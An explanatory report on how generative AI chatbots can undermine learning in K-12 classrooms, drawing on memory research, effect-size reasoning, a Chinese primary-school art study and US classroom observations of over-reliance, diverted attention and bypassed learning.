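# Risks of generative AI in K-12 classrooms: over-reliance, diverted attention and bypassed learning

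## What schools worry about and how learning is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and school students adopted it quickly. By 2025, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 46% of students in its member countries used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. This software can now do much of the work that teachers assign in primary and secondary school, so students can hand in work without learning what it was meant to teach. Some studies find that AI helps students learn and others find that it harms their learning, partly because the studies measured different things.

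English teachers often ask students to write a paragraph explaining the theme of a short story. According to DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, teachers used to read these paragraphs to judge whether students had read the story, had thought about its theme and could put that thought into words. A student who pastes the instruction into a chatbot gets an organised, accurate paragraph within a minute and may never have opened the story. The assignment is useful only as practice for the students who do the writing and as a way for the teacher to see who has understood.

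Longer assignments have the same weakness. *English Class Faces an AI Shakeup. A New Guide Helps Teachers Respond* (Klein, 2026) reports that some English teachers wondered whether to keep teaching the five-paragraph essay, since ChatGPT and Gemini can write one on *The Grapes of Wrath* faster than any person. Homework was never perfect evidence of learning. DeJager, who teaches school psychology, points out that parents have always helped too much and friends have always let each other copy. But students have to persuade a parent or friend to help. In *The End of Homework?* (Toppo, 2026), Eric Cosyn, who co-founded the maths platform ALEKS, says that with generative AI, "the cost of taking a shortcut is zero".

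### Over-reliance, diverted attention and bypassed learning

Over-reliance means using AI so much, or so uncritically, that the student learns less or accepts wrong output. A review of classroom research by Microsoft describes an experiment in which 344 high-school students read short passages about apartheid and the Cuban missile crisis, some with a chatbot to explain the text. The students typed more than 4,000 prompts, six of which questioned whether an answer was correct. That count could exaggerate their trust, since some students may have kept their doubts to themselves or checked the passage instead. It also doesn't show that the answers were wrong. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes another case, in which students copied a chatbot's flawed solutions straight onto their practice sheets.

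Diverted attention is effort that goes to operating the tool or polishing its output instead of the aim of the lesson. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses*, followed a primary-school art class in China whose pupils designed handcrafted dragons with the help of a chatbot and an image generator. The adult assistants in two of the three groups recalled that the children asked them to do the typing more than 90% of the time. One child had not known what questions the chatbot could take. These difficulties took time from a 40-minute art lesson. Unlike a pupil who drifts off to games or videos, a child who spends the lesson working out how to word a request can still look busy with the project. The class's teacher thought the chatbot kept children away from irrelevant web pages.

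A student bypasses the learning goal by getting to the finished product without doing the part that the assignment was meant to teach. The same art teacher was content for groups that drew badly to copy a generated picture, because copying would train their basic skills, but she wanted groups that drew well to come up with their own ideas. Whether copying a generated picture supports or bypasses learning therefore depends on what the student is meant to learn, and can't be judged from the software alone.

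These risks can arise without cheating, even when students use only the help they are allowed. The researchers in the art class encouraged the children to use AI, and the teachers still worried that it might let them skip the learning. *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy'* (Gecker, 2025) gives the example of a secondary school essay on social class in *The Great Gatsby*. Many students now begin by asking ChatGPT to help them "brainstorm", which a teacher may well allow. Within seconds they have a list of ideas with examples and quotations, followed by an offer to draft the introduction. If the point was for students to find something to say about the novel themselves, they have missed it without breaking any rule.

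School rules can also prohibit uses of AI that have students practise the material. One student in Gecker's report learned in her tenth-grade English class to upload study guides to ChatGPT, have it quiz her and ask it to explain the problems she got wrong. A year later, all her teachers had strict bans on AI, so quizzing herself this way for their classes would break the rules.

School staff worry about both cheating and the loss of critical thinking, and surveys differ on which concern is more common. DeJager surveyed 303 educators and other school professionals in Wisconsin and 132 elsewhere in the United States. Academic dishonesty and plagiarism were the most common concern, at about 65% in Wisconsin and 74% elsewhere, while 47% and 53% worried about the difficulty of assessing learning when students use AI. Challenge Success, a school-reform project whose findings Toppo reports, surveyed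 678 staff and found that the erosion of critical thinking was the top concern, at about 58%, ahead of cheating. DeJager's samples are not nationally representative and the two surveys questioned different people, so the rankings are weak evidence of what worries staff most. Many students don't regard using AI for help as cheating. They told Challenge Success that it was like asking a parent or a tutor, or typing a question into Google, so a teacher who objects only that they broke a rule has not given them a reason to do the work themselves.

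### The tools students meet

"Using AI" covers different kinds of software. At home, students mostly use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao, which were not built for teaching. They also encounter AI without choosing to, because search engines now place an AI-written summary above the list of links. A student who looks up the causes of the First World War may read that summary before opening any website.

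Some schools also buy licences for AI assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, which then appear in the programs where students already write and store their work. Grammarly, a writing aid, is hard to categorize. Some of the teachers in Gecker's report welcome it for checking grammar, while others forbid it because it also offers to rewrite sentences. Image generators such as DALL-E, which the art class used, turn a written description into a picture.

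An AI tutor is a chatbot set up for teaching, usually with instructions to give hints and ask questions while withholding the answer. One example is Khanmigo, from the education organisation Khan Academy. ChatGPT has a similar setting called "study mode", which OpenAI released in July 2025. Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, complained to Toppo that developers of such tutors put a "Carefully teach me this stuff" button beside one for "Do everything for me". A tired student can therefore choose to have the work done instead.

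At the launch of study mode, an OpenAI vice president told reporters that ChatGPT, when prompted to teach, "can significantly improve academic performance". Stone (2025), in *How does AI affect how we learn?*, asks whether this claim is supported by research or is marketing. The answer depends a good deal on what "performance" means.

### Task performance and learning

Task performance is the quality of the submitted work, regardless of who or what produced it. Learning is a lasting change in what a student can do without help. Psychologists distinguished the two long before chatbots existed. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a student who crams all night, does well on the test and later cannot remember or apply the material. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us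 look smart?* gives a hypothetical example in which a class averages 90% in a test on the day of the lesson and 60% a week later, with no revision in between. The first score was accurate, but it overstated how much the students would retain.

AI widens the gap. The student who crammed at least knew the material on the morning of the test, but a student with a chatbot may never know it. *Generativism* (2026), a paper on theories of learning, argues that a student who doesn't know the material can still produce essays and code that look just like the work of someone who understands the subject.

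Suppose a student writes a paragraph on a short story alone and gets 12 out of 20. The next week, the same student uses a chatbot to write about another story and gets 17. The chatbot may have supplied everything that earned the five extra marks, or it may have explained what a theme is so well that the student could now earn 17 alone. The mark would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the student learned anything. To find out, the teacher has to set a third story and have the student write about it without the chatbot.

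Testing students without AI is necessary but may not be enough, because a test straight after the lesson, like one after a night of cramming, can measure knowledge that students may soon forget. Yan and colleagues recommend retention tests, which measure what students still know after a delay, and transfer tests, which require them to apply their knowledge to something new. In the reading experiment, researchers waited three days before testing what students remembered and understood.

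Testing students without AI seems right for most of what schools teach, even if they will rarely work without chatbots as adults. Microsoft's review argues that the aim at work is output, so speed and ease are real gains there, while schools aim to teach lasting knowledge and skills that students can use elsewhere. A student who cannot find the theme of a story alone, for example, is poorly equipped to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong. When a lesson's aim is to use AI well, however, the work students do with AI is the right thing to mark.

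### Randomised trials and standard deviations

Even a good test doesn't show what caused the scores. Suppose students who use chatbots for homework do worse on an exam than those who don't. The chatbots may have harmed their learning, or students who were already struggling may have been more likely to use them.

A randomised trial deals with this by assigning students to groups at random. Researchers might draw lots among 200 students so that 100 practise with a chatbot and 100 without. The two groups will then be roughly similar in ability and motivation, so if their later scores differ by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. With only ten students in each group, luck alone could explain a large difference. Researchers sometimes draw lots for whole classes or schools instead, partly because students who have the chatbot share it with classmates who don't.

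Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. Imagine a test with a mean of 70 points and an SD of 10. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of students land between 60 and 80. Now suppose that the group with the chatbot averages 73 and the group without it averages 70:

effect = (73 − 70) / 10 = 0.3 SD

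An effect of 0.3 SD is 3 points on this test and would be 30 points on a test with an SD of 100. On either test, it would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of the students who didn't use the chatbot. A minus sign means that the group with the chatbot did worse.

Yan and colleagues discuss a widely cited meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which covered 69 experiments with ChatGPT and similar tools in schools and universities. It set out to measure "student learning" and reported a large average gain in academic performance, about 0.7 SD, or 7 points on the imaginary test. But *The Wrong Test* (2026) relays a problem that the meta-analysis itself flagged. Of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate, only nine clearly prohibited students from using ChatGPT during the assessment. Another nine allowed it, and 33 did not report whether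 they did.

Random assignment does not solve this problem. If the chatbot group can still use the chatbot during the test, even a flawless trial measures the quality of work done with a chatbot. Yan and colleagues conclude that the 0.7 effect probably reflects immediate success at the task. They are right to hedge, because some of the 33 studies that don't report whether students had the chatbot during the test may well have taken it away. Part of the gain could therefore be learning, though nobody can say how much.

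A Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in K-12 schools found only 20 high-quality studies that could establish causal effects on learning, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. Students often produced stronger work while they had AI, but the gains often disappeared, and sometimes reversed, once they lost access to it.

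## Why finishing a task with AI can teach less than doing it

Decades of memory experiments help explain why work done with a chatbot can teach students little. Psychologists have found that people can do well during practice and remember little of it later, and that they remember things better when they have had to recall them or work them out. A chatbot lets students skip that effort. None of these experiments involved AI, though, and many tested university students on word lists or short passages. They give good reasons to expect harm in schools but can't show how large it is.

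### Recalling and producing answers

Retrieval practice means recalling information from memory, as students do in a quiz. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters and four periods to learn it. One group read the passage in every period. Another read it in the first period only, then spent the other three writing down whatever they remembered, with no feedback. When the test came five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage's ideas and the self-testers 71%. When it came a week later, the rereaders recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%, even though the rereaders had read the passage about 14 times and the self-testers about three.

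A student who asks a chatbot to summarise a chapter and then reads the summary twice is studying like the rereaders, while the tenth-grader who had ChatGPT quiz her on her study guides was practising retrieval. Students can use a chatbot to avoid recalling material or to recall more of it, and that difference matters for learning.

People also remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had University of Toronto students either read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or see only "rapid" and the letter "f" and come up with "fast" themselves. In all five experiments, students remembered the words better when they had produced them. One experiment also tested whether students recognised the cue words, which everyone had simply read, and found no advantage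 there, so the effect was not just due to closer attention to the whole task. Only the words that students had produced themselves showed the benefit, and a student who pastes a question into an AI tool and reads the reply produces none of the answer.

Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, cite pooled gains of 0.5 to 0.56 SD for retrieval practice (recalling material from memory) and 0.4 SD for generation (producing an answer instead of reading it). These gains equal about 4 to 6 points on a test with an SD of 10. But the generation effect was larger for simple tasks such as easy sums and filling in missing letters. The case against reading off the answer is strong for vocabulary, dates and formulae but weaker for complicated work, where the main scientific dispute lies.

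### Desirable difficulties

Retrieval and generation both slow students down. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they make practice harder but improve later memory. Other examples are spreading study over several days and mixing different kinds of problem. In one experiment they describe, people learned formulae for the volumes of different solids. A week later, those who had practised the solids in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one solid at a time.

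Varied practice can help children too. In another experiment, 8- and 12-year-olds threw beanbags at a target on the floor that they couldn't see as they threw. Half practised at one distance, and the other half practised at nearer or farther distances. The researchers then tested everyone at the first group's distance, and the children who had never practised at that distance did better.

Bjork and Bjork explain these results by distinguishing two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it is tied to other knowledge. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength. But the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by studying it again, so a little forgetting between study sessions helps. By this reasoning, having a chatbot's answer on the screen is close to the worst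 condition for practice, because the student can get everything right without drawing on memory.

Many difficulties don't help students learn. A pupil newly arrived in the country who can't read the instructions for a science experiment learns no science from being stuck, so nothing is lost if a chatbot translates them. Bjork and Bjork add that even a useful difficulty becomes undesirable if the learner lacks the knowledge to overcome it, so the right amount of difficulty varies between students. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) points to strong results from spaced maths practice in real schools, but little research on spacing for young children in classrooms. Children's attention and memory develop at different rates, so a teacher can't just copy a schedule that worked for undergraduates.

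### Mistaking a fluent answer for understanding

Students who have learned little often don't notice, so they miss the chance to make up for it. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the rereaders were the most confident that they would remember the passage in a week. They rated their chances at 4.8 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the students who tested themselves three times.

Bjork and Bjork think that rereading makes a text feel familiar and that students mistake that familiarity for understanding. Taking a test doesn't necessarily correct such misjudgements. In one experiment, people learned to recognise the styles of 12 artists. They saw some artists' paintings grouped by artist and the other artists' paintings mixed together. Mixing helped them learn more, but even after the test most believed they had learned better from seeing one artist at a time.

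Psychologists call this checking of one's own knowledge metacognitive monitoring. Chatbots make it harder because their clear explanations leave no gaps for the student to fill. A student who reads a smooth account of photosynthesis doesn't find out which step they couldn't have explained on their own. They could find out in a few minutes by closing the window and writing the account from memory.

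Some evidence from university students fits this. Microsoft describes an experiment in which students had to improve a toy. Those with ChatGPT were more confident in their abilities, and the more useful they found it, the more they overestimated the quality and originality of their work. A student could misjudge their work in this way and still learn something. A finding from programming courses is more relevant because it concerns students' skills. After working with a chatbot, students rated their skills more highly than their graded final assignments justified.

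### Why novices have more to lose

In those programming courses, using a chatbot did the most harm to the students who began with the least knowledge. The weakest students were also harmed most in a large experiment in Turkish high schools.

Experts can use AI more safely than novices, partly because they can judge its output. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, describe classic studies of chess players. After a brief look at a position from a real game, experts could reproduce it far better than novices, but they did no better than novices when the pieces were placed at random. Their skill came from knowing a huge number of positions. Similarly, a history teacher who asks a chatbot for a paragraph on the causes of the First World War will notice if it leaves out the alliances, but a 13-year-old new to the subject has nothing to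 compare the paragraph with.

The other reason is that experts already have the skill they are handing over. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. A journalist who offloads summary writing loses some practice at a skill learned long ago, but a pupil who does the same may never learn it.

### Marks, deadlines and projects

A student who understands all this may still have the chatbot do the homework, because the effort and mistakes of a desirable difficulty come before its benefits. Bjork and Bjork admit they once thought, "somewhat naively", that showing people the benefits would be enough to change how they study.

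Rogers (2025), in *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI*, applies a finding called the effort paradox: people avoid effort when they can, yet they often value things more for having worked at them. Someone may be prouder of a bookcase they put together than of one that came assembled. Rogers hopes that AI tools could give students a similar satisfaction by requiring more effort from them. They might, but students have to make the effort before they feel any pride, and those with homework due the next morning may choose not to.

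Schools add to the temptation by marking the finished work. A teacher can't see how much time went into an essay, so a student who is short of time can get a better mark for less work by outsourcing it. Microsoft cites evidence that students with heavier workloads, and those who put work off, rely more on ChatGPT and remember less. The memory finding is hard to interpret, since students who put work off may remember less anyway. But the link with workload is what we would expect if students are responding to deadlines, and it suggests that laziness is only part of the explanation.

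Projects have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Suppose a group of 12-year-olds has three lessons to design a poster that persuades people to save water. The teacher sets the task only to get the pupils to find out where water goes, argue about which facts would persuade people, and abandon a bad first draft. With a chatbot and an image generator, the group can have an attractive poster in ten minutes. After that, the pupils have little reason to plan or argue, and any changes they make are likely to be to the colours and lettering.

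Microsoft's review reports that university students designing interactive devices with AI brainstormed less, fixed on their early ideas, and had AI fill in the long parts of their documents. When a task interested them, though, they often preferred to work without it. The review also reports that students with AI tend to withdraw from group work and work alone. In the toy experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT made students' solutions much better and somewhat more original. This suggests that it is a useful design tool, but the students' own ability to design toys may not have changed.

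### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A student who does no homework would score 40 out of 100 on next week's test, which students take without AI. The homework consists of ten problems, and each one that the student works alone adds 4 points:

test score = 40 + 4 × (problems worked alone)

Working all ten problems takes the student 60 minutes. The student makes a fair number of mistakes and gets 60 for the homework, but scores 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 on the test. If a chatbot answers eight of the problems and the student works the other two, the homework takes 15 minutes and gets 95, but the test score is 40 + 4 × 2 = 48. Using the chatbot raises the homework mark by 35 points and lowers the test score by 32.

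If the homework and the test each count for half of the final grade, the student who did all the work gets (60 + 80) / 2 = 70. The student who outsourced the homework gets (95 + 48) / 2 = 71.5 and has 45 minutes free, so this grading scheme rewards students for learning less. The test would have to count for more than about 52% of the grade for the student who did the homework to get the higher grade, and even then a student might prefer the free time.

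The result reverses if the chatbot explains instead of answering. Suppose the student still solves every problem but gets an explanation when stuck, and each problem now adds 5 points. Ten problems give 40 + 5 × 10 = 90, which beats the 80 from working alone. The advantage disappears if the chatbot answers two of the ten problems, since the score drops to 40 + 5 × 8 = 80. With three answered by the chatbot, the student scores 40 + 5 × 7 = 75, less than from working alone.

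This all depends on how much a student learns from a problem with help compared with a problem alone. I assumed 5 points with help and 4 alone, but much research suggests the gap could be wider for beginners.

### The case for giving beginners more help

Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. Kirschner and colleagues put its capacity at about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and suspect that people can work with only two or three at once. These limits don't apply to familiar knowledge from long-term memory. Chen and colleagues give the example of solving 2x + 5 = 3. A beginner may have to keep more than a dozen symbols and relations in mind, while someone who knows algebra sees a single familiar pattern. By comparison, the foreign word for "cat" is a single item even for a beginner.

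A beginner who tackles a hard problem alone uses their limited working memory to search for a move that works. Kirschner and colleagues argue that such a student can search for a long time, and even find the answer, but learn almost nothing, because searching leaves no room for noticing why the solution works. They recommend worked examples, which set out a problem and every step of its solution. A chatbot produces roughly this when a student asks it to solve an equation and show the working.

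The evidence for worked examples is good. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies from primary school to college and found an average benefit of 0.48 SD. The comparison was with more standard practice, such as solving problems, according to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works. Prompting students to explain the examples to themselves made the benefit smaller, which is evidence against the idea that more mental effort always means more learning.

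Retrieval practice can also fail with complicated material. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which primary pupils learned to read a bus timetable. Some only studied worked examples, while others studied an example and then solved a problem. In two experiments, the pupils who only studied examples did better. In a third, with a test a week later, solving problems still brought no advantage.

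Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, in *When Instructional Guidance is Needed*, tested the same 47 Year 6 pupils in Chengdu, China, on simple and complex material. The pupils first studied 11 geometry formulae. Those who then had to write the formulae from memory scored 80.9% on a later test, against 71.4% for those who studied them again. Four hours later, the pupils had to find the areas of shapes made from two simpler ones. Those who had worked examples scored 90.9%, against 85.6% for those who only solved problems. The second difference could be due to chance, but the effect of guidance differed between the two tasks by a statistically significant amount. Each test came in the same lesson as the practice, so the results show little about lasting learning, and the tasks differed in more ways than complexity.

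Worked examples help beginners, but as students become more capable, the benefit disappears and then reverses, because a student who can already solve the problem wastes effort reading the steps. Help works best as a scaffold that a teacher provides while the student needs it and then removes. Students are poor judges of when that should happen. Kirschner and colleagues report that weaker students who chose less guided courses tended to like them but learn less, and that abler students who chose highly structured courses also achieved less than they could have.

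A chatbot can supply worked examples at any hour, which many students have never had at home. In the Chengdu lessons, each example came with a similar problem for the pupil to solve. But when a student asks a chatbot to solve the homework itself, the example is also the finished assignment, and the student has no problem left to solve. According to cognitive load theory, a student can learn by studying the solution and then trying another equation, but one who copies it without thinking stores nothing in long-term memory.

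People who are optimistic about AI in schools often compare it with the calculator. A Microsoft review counts calculators among the inventions that people feared and then adapted to satisfactorily, but it gives no arithmetic scores and warns that generative AI may be different. Schools still teach children to add and multiply by hand, and some exams forbid calculators. Once pupils can do arithmetic, a calculator lets them spend a physics lesson on physics. This is a good argument for teaching a skill before letting a tool take it over. It is weaker as reassurance about chatbots, because a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum a word problem calls for, and a chatbot does that too.

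### What each theory predicts

Both theories predict that students who copy answers will do badly on a later test without AI, so poor results from copying can't settle which theory is right. The theories differ on whether students should read a full explanation before trying a problem themselves. Researchers who emphasise generation would have students try the problem first, and Microsoft cites an experiment in which people learned more maths when they did this before getting a chatbot's help. Cognitive load theorists would expect students to learn more by reading the explanation first when the material is complicated and new to them.

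The two explanations also predict different results for AI tutors that withhold answers. If desirable difficulties matter most, students who use these tutors should score higher on delayed tests than students who use ordinary chatbots, even if they get fewer practice problems right. If working memory is the main constraint, beginners given only hints should struggle, and they should do better with a tutor that shows complete solutions first and withdraws them as they improve. Studies should therefore report results for beginners and more advanced students separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

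The research on monitoring implies that students who use chatbots will often say in surveys that they have learned more than their test scores show. The incentive argument implies that, outside the laboratory, outsourcing should be most common where homework counts towards grades and time is short. A well-designed tutor should do little to reduce it while students can easily open a general-purpose chatbot instead. If so, school records should show students spending less time on homework and getting good marks for it, while their exam results fall.

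## What observers saw when students used AI in class projects

A test can show that students learned little from a project, but someone has to watch them work to see where the lesson went wrong. Wang and colleagues, who studied the dragon-making class, knew of no earlier attempt to bring generative AI into the ordinary curriculum of a primary-school classroom. They were interested in project-based learning, in which students learn by planning and making something over one or more lessons, often in groups. Several groups may get stuck on different problems at once, and the researchers hoped that AI could answer some of their questions while they waited for the teacher.

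They worked with two experienced art teachers and 132 children over eight lessons in spring 2024.

| Lessons | Children | Project | AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 24, in grades 3 to 5 | A handcrafted dragon from a Chinese tale | The image generator DALL-E, on one shared computer |
| One | The same 24 | The same dragons | DALL-E and a GPT-4 chatbot, with a laptop and an adult assistant for each group |
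| One | The same 24 | A poster wishing older students luck in the college entrance exam | AskArt, with a laptop and an adult assistant for each group |
| Two | 108, in grade 6 | A poster of a future city | AskArt for six groups, no computers for the other ten |

The researchers designed the AskArt interface after watching the children struggle with ordinary chat windows. No researcher attended the first four lessons and nobody recorded them, so the only account of them comes from the teacher.

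### Working out what to ask

The three groups first used the chatbot in the fifth lesson, making 28 requests to it and the image generator in 40 minutes. The researchers judged from the children's reactions in screen recordings that they found nine answers wrong, 11 correct but unhelpful, and the other eight helpful.

The researchers treat the nine "wrong" answers mostly as a sign that the children had picked the wrong tool, rather than that the AI had made factual errors. One group needed written instructions for making the back of its dragon but asked the image generator. Another asked the chatbot for a picture. A third asked the chatbot what colour its dragon's eyes should be, disliked the reply and gave up on the conversation. The child who hadn't known what questions to ask also hadn't known they could ask a second one: "I thought that was it."

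The children spent this effort working out which window gives pictures and which gives words. It taught them nothing about dragons or papier-mâché, so it diverted their attention from the project. The problem would probably be larger in an ordinary lesson, because two of the three adult assistants did nearly all of their group's typing, which a teacher alone with 24 children could not do. Without the assistants, the children would have had to spend longer at the keyboard or stop using the tools.

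It is harder to say how much of the lesson the tools took up, because the researchers counted requests rather than minutes, and a request can be part of the project. One group asked how to make a dragon's head out of newspaper, saying it found this part very difficult. That is a good question about the craft, and the group might otherwise have asked the teacher. Another group worked out with the chatbot how to reinforce its dragon's body, and got the idea of blue eyes from generated pictures. The six children who filled in a questionnaire gave the tools an average of 5.67 out of 7 for helping their group come up with ideas. This rating is compatible with the 20 disappointing answers out of 28, because a group needs only one good picture to decide what its dragon will look like.

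Nearly half of the requests, 13 of the 28, belonged to a sequence in which the children asked the chatbot for information and then asked the image generator for a picture. Nobody had taught them to do this, and Wang and colleagues see it as evidence that young children can understand what each tool is for. Some of the children may have understood, but one group carried out the sequence by pasting the chatbot's entire answer into the image generator, which a child can do without reading it.

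### What a better interface changed

AskArt put the chatbot, "Think Tank", and the image generator, "Little Painter", side by side. Each opened with an introduction that gave examples from the day's project. Children could speak to the chatbot instead of typing, pick a follow-up question from a list, or select part of an answer and send it straight to the image generator.

Students no longer sent requests to the wrong tool. The younger class had used both tools before, so practice could explain its improvement. The sixth-graders were new to AI in their art lessons and made no such mistakes either, though they were older and had a different assignment, which could also explain the result. Still, a short introduction seems to have removed a good part of the confusion, which suggests that at least some diverted attention comes from bad design and is fairly easy to fix.

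Voice input worked less well. The children used it for 16 of their 25 requests to the chatbot, often in fragments. One group making an exam poster said "blessings related to dragons" without mentioning the exam, and received phrases for New Year, birthdays and weddings. An assistant sometimes had to ask the children what they meant, which the chatbot couldn't infer from their requests. So typing was only part of the difficulty. The children also struggled to explain what they wanted to a chatbot that couldn't see what they were making.

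A teacher might reasonably consider that worth learning, since explaining a need to a stranger is a large part of writing well. The failed request could be the most useful part of a language lesson, but in a single art lesson it takes time away from drawing.

The features that saved the most effort could also reduce how much children think for themselves. Every chatbot answer in AskArt ended with a ready-made request for the image generator, so a child no longer had to decide what the picture should show. A list of follow-ups supplied the next question, so a child no longer had to notice what was missing from an answer. Children rated both features just over 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. An interface can cut the time children spend operating the tool by taking over more of their thinking, so less diverted attention may come with more cognitive offloading.

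This can happen without anyone misbehaving. One of the future-city groups asked the chatbot what a future city might look like, and it mentioned hanging gardens. The children entered the phrase into the image generator, liked the picture and put hanging gardens in their poster. Imagining the city was much of the assignment, and the software had done a good deal of it before the children started drawing. Another group asked the chatbot what words to put on a painting of hanging gardens. It may be a coincidence that two of the six groups had the same idea, or the chatbot may have given everyone similar suggestions.

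Other groups made more of the decisions themselves. For the exam poster, one asked for a picture of a *zhuangyuan*, the top scholar in China's old imperial examinations, then one in a red robe, then a cartoon version, and finally a young cartoon version. The researchers present this as children learning to refine their requests. It could equally be the polishing that worries teachers, with each round improving a picture that the children hadn't made. A log of the requests can't show whether the group was designing a poster, reasoning that a friendly young scholar would cheer up nervous candidates, or just enjoyed seeing new versions.

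### Operators and bystanders

A group of six or more children with one laptop has to decide who uses it. In one of the future-city groups, a child who had emerged as leader appointed two operators, who collected questions from the others, put them to AskArt and reported the answers. This kept the group talking about what it needed, but only the two operators practised asking AskArt questions. They also controlled which questions were put to it and how, and some members took no part.

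Another group let anyone with a question use the laptop. If an answer affected the whole design, the child brought it to the group. Otherwise, the child made the decision alone and told nobody. This gave more children a turn, but the group never discussed some decisions it might have argued over. Here too, children who had already stopped taking part in the group's work did not rejoin it.

Some students sit out group projects even without AI. Wang and colleagues describe uninvolved children only in the groups that had AskArt, so we can't tell from their observations whether AskArt left more children out. The questionnaires offer a rough check, because all 108 sixth-graders filled one in and the researchers randomly chose which three groups in each class would get AskArt.

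| Average rating out of 7 | With AskArt | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the lesson | 6.64 | 5.46 |
| Difficulty of the lesson | 5.39 | 5.16 |
| Own participation in teamwork | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| Own expression of creativity | 5.34 | 5.49 |

Only the difference in satisfaction was statistically significant. It was large, too. The study's test statistic was 3.62, with 43 valid questionnaires from children who had AskArt and 54 from those who didn't, so it is possible to convert the difference into standard deviations:

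effect = 3.62 × √(1/43 + 1/54) ≈ 0.74 SD

The other three results are easy to overinterpret. The lack of a significant difference in creativity doesn't rule out harm from AskArt, because the ratings are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.6. That range is itself too narrow, because it treats each child as independent. Children in the same group had much the same lesson, so the comparison is really between six groups and ten groups.

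Some of the extra satisfaction in the AskArt groups may have had other causes. The other groups had no computers and could see classmates with a laptop and a new gadget, and the three assistants made the lessons unusual. The researchers acknowledge that they should have given the other groups a search engine. They suggest that one might work just as well for a simple poster and let children think about their ideas without having to manage the AI.

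The observers didn't test what the children had learned, and satisfaction is a poor measure of learning. A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues finds that AI tools can improve students' experience of learning even when they don't improve the results. *Exploring the Applications of Generative AI in High School STEM Education* (Masilamony, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a physics experiment with 170 students at a Texas high school, who studied with AI, with Google, or with only their classmates to talk to. AI had some positive effect on performance, but its main effect was on how engaged students were with the subject. The students were revising after a lecture rather than working on a project, so the experiment can't show whether AI distracts from project work.

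### What the art teachers thought

Both teachers had wanted AI in their lessons beforehand and remained mostly positive. The younger children's teacher said they had 40 minutes to find words linking dragons with the entrance exam and finish drawing a poster. "Time was very limited, but with GenAIs, they succeeded," she said. One child reported learning some dragon idioms. The tools seem to have freed time for drawing in that lesson, whereas children lost drawing time when they were puzzling over which window to use.

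But the teachers worried about assignments that students could finish almost entirely with generated material, such as responding to a painting or reproducing an object. The younger children's teacher proposed that children hand in the generated pictures they used, so she could see what they had copied. Her colleague thought both teachers and children would need time to learn how much effort to spend on AI.

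The younger children's teacher thought AI distracted students less than web pages did, because her earlier classes had wandered off topic when they went online. A chatbot has no adverts or videos in the margin, so her view is plausible, but the comparison was uncontrolled. In the AI lessons that the researchers attended, an adult also sat at the screen with each of her groups, which would discourage most nine-year-olds from going off topic.

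The choice between a chatbot and a web search is also becoming less clear, because search results now include AI answers. Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that Fairfax County, a large school district in Virginia, built a browser plug-in to hide these answers from students.

### Visits to American classrooms

The art study covers two teachers who volunteered their classes. Instruction Partners, an American organisation that advises schools on teaching, made a much broader set of observations. During the 2025–26 school year, its *AI in Action Learning Tour* examined 20 products that use AI to analyse students' work or give them feedback, including ChatGPT, Khanmigo and more specialised programs for reading and maths. For each product, the team talked to the company and to educators who used it, and then watched it in use with students. The team observed 32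 classrooms in 16 school systems across seven states and interviewed more than 100 students and 50 teachers.

*New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses* (Schwartz, 2026), which appears to cover the same project, reports some bright spots, along with the project's warning that other products could hurt achievement. The organisation behind the warning isn't opposed to AI. Its chief executive, Emily Freitag, says in the Fordham Institute's *Bans aren't the answer* (2026) that asking whether someone is for or against AI is like asking whether they are for or against electricity. She would rather ask which risks and benefits schools have to manage.

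The 32 visits covered 20 products, an average of fewer than two lessons each. Observers could notice a product giving away answers or a class clicking through feedback without reading it, but they made far too few visits to estimate how common these problems are in the 1,000 or more school systems that use the products. Students may also behave better with a visitor in the room. And the observers saw lessons that teachers had planned around a particular product, while much of the copying that worries schools happens at home with a general-purpose chatbot.

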